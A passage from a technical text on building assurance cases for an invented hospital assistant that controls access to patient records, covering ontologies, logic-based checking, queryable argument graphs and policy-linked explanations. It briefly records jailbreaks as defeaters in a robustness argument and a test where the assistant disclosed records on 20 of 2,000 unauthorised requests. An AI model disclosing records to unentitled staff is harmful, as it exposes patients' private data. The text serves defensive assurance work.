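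People also miss words used with two meanings. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, had two reviewers look for fallacies in three published safety cases. In a case for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, each reviewer marked two passages as a fallacious use of language, but not the same two. They agreed more on another air traffic case, where one reviewer marked six passages and the other marked two of those six. The sample is small, but it suggests that careful reading alone is an unreliable way to find a word with two meanings.

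### Defining "treating" and "emergency"

An ontology reduces the risk by giving each sense its own definition. It contains classes (kinds of things) and relations, and can also contain constraints on what can be true of them. The hospital's ontology covers the things the assistant's claims are about, while OntoGSN covers the parts of the argument.

To define "treating", the hospital uses four classes: clinical staff, patients, episodes of care and care tasks. Mr Okafor's hernia repair, from referral to discharge, is an episode, and checking one of his prescriptions is a task. A member of staff *performs* a task, a task *belongs to* an episode, and an episode *concerns* a patient. The constraints are that every task belongs to exactly one episode and every episode concerns exactly one patient. A task is open from the moment someone accepts it until they sign it off. The definition is then:

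treating(*x*, *p*) ⇔ clinical(*x*) ∧ ∃*t* ∃*e* (performs(*x*, *t*) ∧ open(*t*) ∧ belongsTo(*t*, *e*) ∧ concerns(*e*, *p*))

In words, *x* is treating patient *p* if *x* is a member of clinical staff with an open task in one of *p*'s episodes of care. The ontology uses a separate relation, *rostered for*, to describe the rota. Claim 1 in the faulty argument is now about people rostered for Mr Okafor, and claim 2 is about people treating him. To connect them, the hospital would also need to claim that everyone rostered for a patient is treating that patient, which anyone who has worked on the ward knows is false.

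The definition also settles the case the ward managers disagreed about. The pharmacist is treating Mr Okafor while she has his prescription to check. The infection-control nurse still isn't treating anyone, because her work on an outbreak isn't part of any single patient's episode.

A harder case is a radiologist in another building who reads one scan before Mr Okafor's operation. She isn't on the ward's rota, so the old sense of "treating" excludes her. Under the new definition, she is treating him from the time she accepts the scan until she signs her report, and during that time she can look up the earlier operation that explains an odd shadow. If she asks to see his records a week later because she is curious about how the surgery went, the assistant refuses her request.

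The radiologist's case also reveals three problems. First, if the surgeon rings the next morning with a question about the radiologist's report, the radiologist's task is closed, so somebody has to open a new one before she can see the record. Second, while the task is open, she can read Mr Okafor's psychiatric notes, as the surgeon can, because the rule still treats the record as a single unit. Third, the conventional program that controls access to the records still checks the rota, so it would block her even when the assistant would show her the record. Unless the hospital changes that program too, the equivocation will remain in its system even though its argument no longer contains it.

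The hospital needs two classes to define "emergency". An emergency is a state of a patient in which waiting for the usual permission would risk death or serious harm. A declaration is an event in which a named member of clinical staff tells the assistant that a particular patient is in that state. The hospital's claims already depend on declarations, which are all the assistant can observe. The duty manager can separately check how often declarations match real emergencies by reviewing the alerts. To define a declaration, the hospital must also specify whose record it opens. The earlier claim allowed clinical staff to see "any record" in an emergency, and the hospital now narrows this to the record of the patient named in the declaration.

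### Borrowing terms from the law

The hospital can take some of its terms from published vocabularies such as the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which provides machine-readable terms for personal data, the purposes and legal basis for using it, and the parties involved. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains this vocabulary. An extension links terms to articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

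Article 9 of the GDPR permits the use of health data when it is necessary for purposes including medical diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services, subject to further conditions. The radiologist's work is plainly diagnosis, so a lawyer may not need to ask whether it is also treatment. The hospital's rule is narrower, because it doesn't let managers look at records to run the service. If the hospital recorded "treating" as equivalent to the legal purpose, it would create a new equivocation between what the law permits and what the hospital permits. It should instead record "treating" as the narrower term.

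In 2022, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis introduced the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which relates AI systems to the EU's AI Act. It has terms for a system's domain, purpose, capability, user and the people it affects, which together help a developer check whether the Act classes the system as high-risk. Other terms, based on international risk-management standards, cover the sources of risks, their consequences and the measures that control them. The first version of AIRO followed a draft of the Act, so anyone who uses such a vocabulary in an assurance case should state which version of the law it reflects.

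### Linking claims to definitions

A definition is useful only if the claims refer to it. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from the Object Management Group (OMG), lets authors connect the words of a claim to a controlled vocabulary. (A metamodel defines the kinds of elements that a model may contain, and the models here are assurance cases.)

*Model based system assurance using the structured assurance case metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) uses the claim "Hazard H1 is sufficiently mitigated" as an example. "Hazard" is a category, linked to the definition of a hazard in the format of the project's hazard log. "H1" is a term that stores the location of the log and a query that retrieves the entry on H1. "Sufficiently mitigated" is an expression, which in the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) means a phrase or sentence in the vocabulary.

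A reviewer can follow the link from H1 to find out which hazard the claim is about. Storing the phrase "sufficiently mitigated" as an expression helps much less. It lets every claim use the same words, but somebody still has to define how much mitigation is sufficient.

OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.3* (SACM) makes the link from a structured expression to the vocabulary optional, so an assurance case can use terms without defining them. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3 as the formal version since October 2023 and a beta of version 2.4 from September 2026.

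Vocabularies become more important when two organisations combine their assurance cases. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.2* includes a "binding" that connects terms from separate vocabularies. If the rota software's supplier uses the term "assigned", the hospital can use a binding to record how that term relates to "treating". The hospital still needs evidence that the relation is true, because the binding only records it.

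NASA's AdvoCATE tool connects an ontology to much more of the case, including the hazard log, the requirements and the list of components. *Ontology-integrated Model-based Assurance Cases* (2020) illustrates this with an underwater vehicle that surveys the seabed and objects such as mines. The vehicle's route planner includes a controller that learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. AdvoCATE represents the vehicle's parts as instances of general concepts, and engineers can add new concepts. For example, they define a detached fin as one that has no lift-drag efficiency in any of its degraded states, even when all its working actuators are driving it. This definition depends on what the fin can still do, which engineers can measure.

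In one hazard from the example, the planner keeps the vehicle on its current heading even though it leads to a collision. The ontology has separate entries for the desired, current and collision-course headings. AdvoCATE can use these entries when it fills in a template argument, so the generated claims don't depend on how each author understands "heading".

Even so, one of the paper's own queries uses "allocation" in two senses, as the paper acknowledges. The query looks for requirements allocated to the planner, meaning those the planner is responsible for meeting, but it also mentions hazards allocated to the fins, meaning hazards located there. The software can distinguish the senses because one applies to requirements and the other to hazards. A person could easily misread "allocated to the fins", so separate names would be safer.

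In 2020, the ontology was not yet fully linked to the wording of claims. The developers were working on a structured language that would let authors build claims from ontology terms and let the tool check whether each claim was well formed.

### Checking the meaning of a case with logic

CLARISSA, a set of tools that Honeywell, Adelard, SRI International and university researchers developed for the US defence research agency DARPA, translates a whole assurance case into a logic program. Whoever writes the case first splits each claim into objects, properties and an environment. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) applies CLARISSA to an assurance case for using ArduCopter, an open-source drone system, for autonomous surveillance. The top claim is that the ArduCopter software (the object) is fit for purpose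 (the property) in its intended environment.

They also discuss a more everyday case, a father deciding whether a student called Tim is a safe enough driver to take his teenage son to a football game. Tim's licence is evidence that he can drive, but if he got it in a different state from where the game is, the evidence and the claim have different environments. A reader could miss this difference in ordinary prose, but it is easier to notice when every claim has a separate entry for the environment.

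When a claim covers several objects, the author also has to specify whether the property applies to them together or to each one separately, and the translation preserves this choice. For example, "The high-level and low-level requirements are consistent" could mean that the two sets agree with each other or that each set is free of contradictions.

CLARISSA then passes the case to s(CASP), a logic-programming system. Items of evidence become facts, steps of the argument become rules, and the top claim becomes a query. The system searches backwards from the query for rules and facts that establish it, and displays the reasons it finds. If the query fails, the user can run its negation to see why. Murugesan and colleagues describe six checks.

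| Check | Fault it detects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The top claim doesn't follow, or an objection remains unresolved | An objection to one of the claims about Tim's driving still stands |
| Use of templates | A reusable argument has the wrong kind of object or lacks required evidence | Someone applies a general "safe driver" argument to Tim without all the evidence it requires |
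| Consistency | One object has incompatible properties | "Has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" |
| Adequacy | A property needed for a claim is missing | Nothing in the case establishes that the ArduCopter software is innocuous |
| Completeness | Some members of a class lack a property that all of them need | The ArduCopter security assessment has no record of completion |
| Compatibility of templates | Two reusable arguments don't belong together | Requirements testing at level C of the aviation guidelines, with code coverage at level A |

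The missing "innocuous" property only illustrates what a failure looks like, but the check on the ArduCopter assessments traced its failure to the security assessment. Murugesan and colleagues report good feedback from people who wrote and evaluated cases in avionics and nuclear power, but don't say how many faults the checks catch or miss.

The checks depend on rules that people must write. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Analysis of Assurance Cases using s(CASP)*, point out that "good driver" and "bad driver" are opposites in English but may not be in logic. Unless a rule declares them incompatible, the system will accept that Tim is both. The SLEEC checker likewise needed a rule declaring that muting notifications is incompatible with sending a warning.

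Equivocation can also remain after the translation. If someone enters "treating" as the property in both claims in the argument about Mr Okafor, s(CASP) will match the two and derive the false conclusion. The result might be more persuasive than the original because it comes with a formal proof. CLARISSA's developers have added language models that extract the objects, properties and environments from ordinary text, but they describe this support as limited. A model that gave both senses of "treating" the same label would build the mistake into the program.

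The hospital can use the ontology to catch the mistake. It can write an adequacy rule that requires evidence of an open care task for every claim that someone is treating a patient. The tester's evidence about the rota would then fail the check, and the missing task would appear in the explanation.

### When a fact is missing

Suppose the referral system is slow one morning. The radiologist has Mr Okafor's scan on her screen, but the hospital's data don't yet contain the task that links her to him. Whether the assistant refuses her depends on what its designers assumed about missing facts.

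Under the closed-world assumption, a fact missing from the data is assumed to be false. The radiologist therefore counts as not treating Mr Okafor, and the assistant refuses to show her the record. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown, so the data don't establish whether she may see the record. The hospital needs another rule for these cases, such as asking her for the referral number.

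Ordinary databases make the closed-world assumption, so if a member of staff isn't listed as treating Mr Okafor, a query counts them as not treating him. OWL, the W3C's standard language for ontologies, makes the open-world assumption, which can surprise people who write constraints in it. If the ontology requires every scan to have a radiologist and the data name none for a particular scan, an OWL reasoner infers that the scan has a radiologist whose identity is unknown, instead of reporting an error. To get a warning about the missing name, the hospital has to run a separate closed-world check.

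Refusing the radiologist may make the closed-world assumption look like the cautious choice, but it isn't always. The sealed employee records are a counterexample. Outside an emergency, the hospital could write the rule for staff other than the named doctor in either of these ways:

- show(*x*, *p*) ← treating(*x*, *p*) ∧ *not* sealed(*p*)
- show(*x*, *p*) ← treating(*x*, *p*) ∧ ¬sealed(*p*)

Here, *not* means the program can't prove the record is sealed, while ¬ means it can prove the record is unsealed. s(CASP) supports both kinds of negation. If the data about a seal are missing, the rule with *not* shows the record and the rule with ¬ doesn't.

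| Missing fact | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist is treating Mr Okafor | Refuse | Unknown, so ask for the referral number |
| An employee's record is sealed | Show | Unknown, so check with the records office |

The closed-world assumption protects privacy when the missing fact would have granted access, but exposes the record when that fact would have blocked it. The hospital should therefore decide for each relation whether to make the assumption, based on how complete its data are and which mistake would be worse.

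It also has to justify the choice. Greenwell and colleagues describe the fallacy of "arguing from ignorance", which supports a claim by citing a lack of evidence that it is false. Their example is the claim that no further hazards exist because nobody has evidence of any. The reasoning is acceptable if a sufficiently exhaustive search has found no counter-evidence. Likewise, the hospital can treat a missing seal as no seal only if it has good evidence that every seal reaches the data promptly, which becomes a side-claim in the case.

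CLARISSA's completeness check makes a closed-world assumption about the assurance case. An assessment with no record of completion counts as incomplete, even if somebody finished it. This seems right for a reviewer, since the burden of proof is on the people making the case. But a claim that nobody has supported yet shouldn't count as refuted, so the version of the tools described in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, by Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, gives each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported.

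### Making sure the definitions match reality

An ontology can be free of contradictions and still describe the hospital wrongly. Suppose it states that exactly one person reads each scan, but in practice a trainee reads the scan first and a consultant checks it. Only the consultant is recorded in the data, so nothing contradicts the constraint, but the assistant refuses the trainee. Consistency checks compare statements with one another, so finding this error requires someone who knows how the radiology department works. The AdvoCATE paper therefore has subject-matter experts validate the ontology.

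The assistant may also fail to use the ontology's categories. It is a neural network, so including the definition of "treating" in its instructions doesn't guarantee that the definition determines its answers. It might instead respond to a confident tone, or to the word "consultant" in a job title. Those cues could lead to the right answer on ordinary requests so often that nobody notices the failure.

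The hospital therefore needs evidence that "treating" has the same meaning in its policy, its ontology and its assistant. To compare the policy with the ontology, it can apply the formal definition to the fifty requests it gave the ward managers. Suppose the results differ from the managers' answers on two requests, both from specialists whom a colleague had asked for quick advice without creating a task. The hospital might decide that advice counts as a care task and change the ontology. It then needs new requests for the next comparison, because it has adjusted the definition to fit the old ones. Even if the results matched the managers' answers on fifty new requests drawn at random, the true rate of disagreement could be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence.

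The ontology also has to match what happens on the wards. An auditor could follow the care of a few patients for a day, write down everyone who takes part, and compare the list with the open tasks in the data. People on the list who have no open task would be wrongly refused access to records. Open tasks that nobody is working on would leave records open to people who no longer need them.

Testers can check the assistant by changing one fact at a time. If they close the radiologist's task and leave her message the same, the assistant should switch from showing the record to refusing. If they leave the task open and change her job title or make her sound less confident, the answer should stay the same. Good results would support the claim that the assistant's answers follow the definition for similar requests, but they wouldn't establish that anything inside the network corresponds to a care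 task.

The hospital can make this last comparison easier by having the conventional program apply the definition, so that the assistant no longer decides who is treating whom. The assistant would still have to work out which patient a request is about. If a nurse treating Mr Okafor asks for "the man in bed 12" just after he has been moved out of that bed, the assistant could return the record of the patient who took his place.

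## Storing the case as data that can be queried and updated

The invented hospital has now redefined "treating", narrowed its emergency exception and considered moving part of the rule into a conventional program. If its assurance case is a text document, someone has to find and edit every passage these decisions affect. "Treating" appears in two claims, in the testers' instructions and in the reasons the assistant gives for refusing. If the editor misses one of these, the case describes a system the hospital no longer runs.

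A document can also go out of date even when nobody makes an editing mistake. Once the hospital installs version 5 of the assistant, the test log for version 4 no longer supports a claim about the assistant in use on the wards. A new exception to the rule can make a previously correct refusal wrong, even though the old test report still lists it as a pass.

Assurance cases also usually repeat information from requirements documents and test reports. In *An Ontology for Safety Assurance Information Management*, Almendra, Silva and Campelo (2025) point out that this duplication can raise costs and create inconsistencies as a project grows. They use public documents about a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief. One requirement sets a minimum time between doses to prevent the hazard of too many doses. The assurance case report mentions this hazard but the requirements document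 doesn't, so an engineer could read all the requirements, shorten the minimum time and never learn that the change had brought the hazard back.

The alternative is to store the case as a graph. Each statement, called a triple, links two items by a named relation, as in "test log 12 *tests* assistant version 4" or "the Emergency claim *interprets* the exception". A database of triples is called a triplestore. When version 5 replaces version 4, a program can start from version 4 and follow the links to every log and claim that depends on it. Lockheed Martin (2024) uses the term "digital assurance case" for a case meant for machines to use. Such a case holds the evidence, the arguments, the links between items and the links to particular configurations of the system.

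### How OntoGSN represents an argument

OntoGSN, the ontology of assurance arguments from fortiss, stores GSN cases as data that can be queried and updated (Bueno Momčilović, 2025). It turns each GSN element into an OWL class and the two kinds of arrow into the relations *supportedBy* and *inContextOf*. OWL can state that neither relation links an item to itself or runs in both directions between two items, so a reasoner will reject two goals that support each other. A separate rule catches circles of three. GSN also forbids a circle of four goals, but these checks would miss it, and finding it would take a query.

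The revision of January 2026 has 51 if-then rules that a reasoner can apply to a case. These two, for example, carry the effect of an invalid assumption to the claims that depend on it:

- Assumption(*a*) ∧ valid(*a*, false) ∧ inContextOf(*b*, *a*) → valid(*b*, false)
- Assumption(*a*) ∧ inContextOf(*b*, *a*) ∧ supportedBy(*b*, *c*) ∧ Goal(*c*) → inContextOf(*c*, *a*)

The first rule marks a claim as invalid if it depends on an invalid assumption. The second passes an assumption down from a claim to the goals that support it. Suppose the hospital attaches the assumption "the care-task data are up to date" to its compliance claim, and an audit finds that the data are a week behind. The reasoner marks the compliance claim as invalid, along with every goal directly below it. That wrongly includes the Emergency claim, which doesn't depend on care tasks. The second rule can also miss goals that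 do depend on the assumption, because it works only from goal to goal. If the author has put a strategy in between, the goals beneath the strategy don't inherit the assumption.

The hospital could instead attach the assumption to the Refusal and Access claims, which do depend on it. It would then need a third rule to carry the problem up to the compliance claim. This rule marks a goal as invalid if one of its supports is invalid and another is valid, so it works here if somebody has marked the Emergency claim as valid. If nobody has marked any of the supports as valid, the rule doesn't apply, and a goal whose supports are all invalid isn't marked as invalid. Anyone who relies on these rules should first test them on a small case with known faults.

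Defeaters usually take effect in two stages. A true claim that challenges part of an argument first puts that part in doubt. Once the authors record that they have developed the challenge, the part counts as defeated, and another rule marks it as invalid. But a valid item of evidence can defeat part of an argument immediately.

OntoGSN's developers illustrate the method with a case about a language model's robustness to people who try to trick it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. When somebody discovers one, they can add it to the graph as a defeater and link it to the goals it challenges. A stored query then finds the affected parts of the argument by selecting every defeater whose text contains "jailbreak" and following the *challenges* links to goals and strategies. Other stored queries list the lowest goals in the robustness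 argument that have no evidence, and evidence added more than 180 days ago.

The jailbreak query would miss a defeater whose author wrote "a prompt that gets around refusals" instead of "jailbreak". It also returns only the parts of the case that a defeater challenges directly, so a developer who wants the claims above them has to follow *supportedBy* upwards.

The developers acknowledge that OntoGSN doesn't check whether a statement's text is well formed or makes sense. It would accept "the assistant is purple" as support for the compliance claim. It also can't determine whether a claim is true. Users enter whether their evidence is true, and a rule then marks any goal supported by a true item of evidence as true. The hospital's test log correctly records that the copy of the assistant agreed to 20 of 2,000 unauthorised requests. If someone links the log directly to the claim of at most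 one wrongful disclosure per 100,000, the reasoner will infer that the claim is true. In CAE, this step would need a side-claim to justify going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and the log alone couldn't support one.

An OntoGSN case can also draw on live data. Fortiss instructs users to model the system and its surroundings in a second ontology, link that ontology's elements to the claims, and write queries that fetch current data from the running system. Users then add rules for what counts as a failure, and schedule the queries and the reasoner to run one after the other. The hospital could use this to check every night whether the care-task data are up to date.

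### Generating the argument from stored evidence

OntoGSN starts with an existing argument, but a program can also write much of the argument if the evidence is in a suitable database. The Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK) is an open-source triplestore for this purpose, developed in the same DARPA programme as CLARISSA. Some teams put evidence into RACK, and others used it.

*DesCert* (2022) describes how one of the projects supplied requirements, test cases, analysis results, proofs and code, together with data about them, such as tool settings. Relations such as "WasGeneratedBy" and "WasDerivedFrom" record where each item came from, so if an analysis tool turns out to have a bug, a query can find the results that tool generated. All of this has to follow RACK's ontology, and software can check that it does, so the same query works on evidence from different teams.

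To generate an argument, the program also needs a pattern with blanks. For the pain-relief pump, the pattern could be "hazard ___ is under control because the pump meets requirement ___, as test ___ confirms". A query finds every hazard in the database, along with its requirement and test, and the program fills in one branch of the argument for each hazard. If a requirement has no test, the test blank stays empty, so the engineers can see what is missing. After a change, they run the program again instead of editing the old argument.

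The same approach works for the design of a system. In *Resolute*, Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014) address the risk that a design changes during development and no longer matches its assurance case. Their tool generates the case from a model of the system's architecture, a set of logical rules and the results of formal analyses. They argue that such cases are more rigorous than traditional ones because they are based on logic and connected directly to the model.

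This is reasonable where the rules are right, but somebody has to write the rules and patterns, and a mistake in one recurs in every branch the program generates. The pump pattern, for instance, has a side-claim that meeting the requirement is enough to control the hazard, which may be true for most hazards on the list but false for one. The database also has to contain the reasons. Almendra and colleagues criticise earlier tools for keeping most of the reasons in the finished case, which engineers then have to synchronise by hand. Their ontology stores the reasons with the requirements and hazards. A reasoner infers links that nobody entered, and separate queries look for gaps. Practitioners they surveyed found the questions about gaps useful, which is some evidence that the approach helps, but it doesn't show how many faults the approach finds.

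### Updating the case automatically

Developers often build, test and release AI systems through an automated pipeline, which can produce a new version every day. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao 2026, AAAI-26) proposes that the pipeline should update the safety case too. The basic unit is a machine-readable assertion with six parts: a property, a plain description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the conditions under which the result holds. One example records that an image classifier was 85% accurate under a standard attack, and names the dataset and software version. The evidence includes a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if the file does. If the hospital did the same, nobody could accidentally present a result for version 4 as evidence about version 5.

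Formal rules then combine the assertions. Zhao's main example is a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. It has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95, and its developers add 2,000 from a less reliable source with an accuracy of 0.80. The pipeline calculates the new value as a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is correct for the documents, but someone could misread it as the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. If most users ask about the new documents, the answers could be much less accurate.

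Another of Zhao's rules can overstate robustness. When two models vote on an answer, Zhao suggests that a conservative rule might give the pair the lower of their two robustness scores, so that 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.6. With these scores, the first model fails on 20% of inputs and the second on 40%. If they fail on different inputs, both are right on only 40% of all inputs, and the pair scores 0.4 if a split vote counts as a failure. Each combination rule therefore depends on a side-claim, as the hospital's multiplication of two failure rates did. Automation makes it easy to apply a rule thousands of times without anyone checking its side-claim again.

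Zhao also has the system monitor the chatbot after release. In the example, a check of 1,000 answers finds that the rate of factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy requires a rate below 3%, so the system alerts the engineers. Because the rate is also above 4%, it automatically restores the previous version. This is quick but may not reduce the errors. Zhao suggests that users had probably moved to topics that the original documents cover poorly, and the previous version could easily have the same gap.

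The framework is a proof of concept with one worked example. Zhao accepts that it works best with evidence that is certain and can be expressed as a number. For other judgements, Zhao proposes a digitally signed expert review, which the policy can require before release. The hospital would need a review like this for its adequacy claim, since no metric in the pipeline measures whether clinicians think the rule is good enough.

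Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, start from regulation instead of the pipeline. They argue that periodic audits of documents can't keep up with AI agents, which use tools, start other agents and may exist only briefly. Their ontology links a regulation to a claim, the claim to risks and policies, and those risks and policies to a control, a measure that keeps a risk within limits. The control produces evidence, which an auditor evaluates, and the findings go back to the people who govern the system.

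In the hospital, the chain might start with data protection law, which links to the claim that only entitled staff see records, and then to the record rule and the program that enforces it. The program's logs are the evidence. If the program fails, a query can find which legal duty the hospital may now be breaching.

"Posture" is a cybersecurity term for an organisation's state of protection as shown by continuous monitoring. TAIP converts results from different tools into success or failure, then combines them into a verdict on a claim, a system, an organisation or a network of organisations. This makes very different evidence comparable, but it discards the margin by which each result passed or failed, so a control that only just meets its target counts the same as one that has never failed.

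Lupo and colleagues used a benchmark of readiness for continuous assurance to compare thirteen existing frameworks, including ALTAI, a self-assessment questionnaire from the European Commission's expert group, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. They concluded that these frameworks are still centred on documents and lack the automation and monitoring that AI agents require. A low score on this benchmark doesn't mean that a framework is bad at finding problems. They then scored TAIP on the same benchmark and gave it Level 4, or "posture-ready". That score is weak evidence for TAIP, because they had designed it to fill the gaps that their own benchmark identified.

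They also tried TAIP on a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. They divided the Australian government's AI guardrails into claims, attached evidence to each claim and worked out the resulting posture. The trial is better evidence that the steps are practical than that the posture is right, because another assessor might divide the same guardrails into different claims and reach a different posture. Whether anyone still understands a case that updates itself is a separate question.

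### Rewording the emergency exception

Suppose the hospital's managers are worried about false declarations, so they change the rule: *show a patient's record only to staff treating that patient, except in an emergency that a second member of clinical staff confirms.* (This example is invented too.) If every item in the graph has a *dependsOn* link to each item it relies on, one query finds everything that the new wording could affect:

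`SELECT ?item WHERE { ?item :dependsOn+ :emergencyException }`

The plus sign makes the database follow the links for any number of steps, so the query finds the definition of a declaration, the claims that use this definition, and the tests whose expected answers come from those claims.

| Item | Effect of the new wording | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a declaration | It involves only one person | Adds a confirmation and decides who may give it |
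| Refusal, Emergency and Priority claims | Each depends on whether there is an emergency | Rewords and reviews them |
| Claim about declared emergencies | The assistant acts on one person's word | Makes the assistant wait for confirmation, and decides when it alerts the duty manager |
| Side-claim that the claims cover the rule | An unconfirmed emergency is a new kind of request | Adds it to the table of possible requests |
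| Explanation for showing a record in an emergency | It names only the person who declared the emergency | Names both people |
| Explanation for refusing clinical staff who aren't treating the patient | It doesn't mention confirmation | Tells them that a second person must confirm an emergency |
| Tests with a declared emergency | Some correct answers change from "show" to "refuse" | Corrects the answers, adds confirmed emergencies and reruns the tests |
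| Test with 2,000 unauthorised requests | It has no unconfirmed emergencies, which the old rule allowed | Adds some, reruns the test and recalculates the overall failure rate |
| Adequacy claim | Its evidence is about the old exception | Consults clinicians and patients again |

The result also includes the compliance claim, which depends on all the others. It doesn't include the Access claim, because staff treating a patient don't need an emergency to see an unsealed record. The hospital should mark the items in the table as "in doubt" rather than "invalid", since some may need only a quick check.

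The query can flag the adequacy claim for review, but it can't show what is wrong with the new rule. The rule now prevents a junior doctor who is alone at night from opening the record of a collapsing patient from another team. A clinician would probably notice this at once, and the hospital could let the duty manager confirm emergencies by phone.

The table covers only the change in wording. The hospital also has to change the system, which can affect much more of the case. If it adds the new sentence to the assistant's instructions, the assistant's answer to any request could change, because nobody can reliably predict how a language model will respond to a revised prompt. The hospital then has to rerun all its tests of the assistant, including those for the Access claim. If the conventional program handles confirmation and the assistant stays the same, the hospital can keep many of the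 old results and concentrate on testing the program. To distinguish these situations, the graph must link each test log to the model version and the exact instructions the assistant had at the time.

Zhao's framework would recheck only the items that depend on the change and reuse the stored results for the rest. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on the closed-world assumption that any link not recorded doesn't exist. If nobody recorded that a refusal message depends on the exception, the query leaves it out and staff keep getting the old message. The hospital can look for missing links by having a tester and a ward manager list the effects of a few changes by hand, then comparing their lists with the query's results. The ward manager might remember the laminated card beside each terminal that tells staff how to declare an emergency, which nobody had added to the graph.

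## Explaining a decision by the policy clause that governs it

When the invented hospital's assistant refuses a request, its message may be all the person asking learns about the rule. "Access denied under the records policy" does not let anyone check the decision. An explanation that links a decision to a policy needs to include the clause and its version, the facts the system relied on, the definitions that connect those facts to the clause, the exceptions the system considered, and the outcome.

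Suppose the radiologist asks for Mr Okafor's record a week after reading his scan, and the hospital has by now adopted the reworded emergency exception.

| Part | In the radiologist's refusal |
|---|---|
| Clause and version | Record rule, version 2, in force since 1 June: "show a patient's record only to staff treating that patient, except in an emergency that a second member of clinical staff confirms" |
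| Facts | The radiologist asked for Mr Okafor's record at 14:00 on 12 June. Her only task for him was to read one scan, and she signed it off at 14:00 on 5 June |
| Definitions | Clinical staff are treating a patient while they have an open task in one of the patient's episodes of care. Signing off a task closes it |
| Exceptions | The data contain no declared emergency for Mr Okafor |
| Outcome | Refused |

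Each part lets somebody catch a different mistake. Without the definition, the radiologist could reasonably object that she did treat Mr Okafor. The times let her point out that the surgeon gave her a new task this morning and the referral system hasn't recorded it yet. Without the exceptions, nobody could tell whether the assistant had checked for an emergency. An auditor who reads the refusal next year needs the version of the rule, because it may have changed again by then.

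An explanation can also reveal the information that the rule protects. If the porter asked about his neighbour, Mr Okafor, and received an explanation this full, he would learn that Mr Okafor is a patient and has had a scan. The hospital should therefore store the whole explanation but show each person only the parts they are entitled to see.

### Different questions from users, auditors and engineers

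People also want different things from an explanation. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) introduced an ontology of the same name that classifies explanations by the question they answer and the knowledge they need. The first version had nine types. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) describes a second version with fifteen.

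Conditions written in OWL define what each type of explanation must contain. A contrastive explanation, for instance, answers "why this and not that?" and needs two possible recommendations, the facts that led to one, and the facts that would have led to the other. In the ontology's example, a doctor asks why a system recommends drug B over drug A. The answer combines a fact about the patient that makes drug A insufficient with a guideline that favors drug B. If a system stores its explanations in this form, a reasoner can infer which types they belong to.

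The ontology doesn't assign its types to particular readers, but in the hospital a sensible division might look like this:

| Reader | Question | Type | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Why could I see this record last week but not today? | Contrastive | Both decisions, and the closed task that separates them |
| Radiologist | What if I had an open task? | Counterfactual | The decision under changed facts |
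| Radiologist | Who can review this refusal? | Responsibility | The person or team in charge |
| Auditor | What steps led to the refusal? | Trace-based | A record of each step |
| Auditor | Does the system treat agency nurses fairly? | Fairness | The data behind the decisions and their consequences |
| Engineer | What data did the assistant use? | Data | The records it consulted, and its training and test data |
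| Engineer | Has it handled a request like this before? | Case-based | A similar earlier request with its explanation |

The policy-linked refusal is closest to the trace-based type, which engineers will want as well. But none of the fifteen descriptions mentions a policy clause or its version, so the hospital would have to add a more specific type that requires both. The conditions also check only that the required elements are present, so a trace that records the wrong steps would still meet them.

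A trace may not be what users want most. Chari and colleagues planned a decision-support system with a panel of three diabetes specialists, then walked clinicians through a prototype using the case of a complex patient. More than half the time, the clinicians needed "everyday" explanations, which appeal to general or professional experience, or "contextual" ones, which bring in the wider situation. The study was small and concerned treatment advice, where clinicians weigh evidence, whereas someone refused access to a record probably cares more about what to do next. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, suggest that ontologies can help adjust how general or specific an explanation is for its audience. For example, the radiologist might read "you have no open task for this patient", while the auditor sees the task number and the time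 the radiologist signed it off.

### Using a proof as the explanation

A program can produce these parts by applying the rules and printing its proof. s(CASP), which CLARISSA uses to check whole assurance cases, can also decide single requests, such as whether the radiologist may see the record. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) describes how to turn a successful proof into a "justification tree", with each conclusion above the conditions that establish it. Templates then put the tree into ordinary language.

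One example is a program that chooses an eye treatment for Peter, a short-sighted student who likes sport and is afraid to touch his eyes. It recommends an intraocular lens, which goes inside the eye. The tree also shows why the alternatives were rejected: Peter can't afford laser surgery, glasses are impractical for sport, and contact lenses would require him to touch his eyes.

In the tree, money is tight because Peter is a student and doesn't have rich parents. The program has no information about his parents, but it makes the closed-world assumption, so "not rich parents" appears next to facts that somebody entered. The hospital's templates should distinguish missing information from entered facts. For example, the accurate wording is "the data contain no declared emergency", because the program doesn't have enough information to conclude that there is no emergency.

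For a refusal, the proof has to rule out every way of getting permission. Leaving aside the named doctor's access to sealed records, the hospital has two rules that allow access:

- show(*x*, *p*) ← treating(*x*, *p*) ∧ *not* sealed(*p*)
- show(*x*, *p*) ← clinical(*x*) ∧ confirmedEmergency(*p*)

The assistant refuses if both rules fail, and a rule fails if any one of its conditions does. s(CASP) builds the matching rule for refusals automatically:

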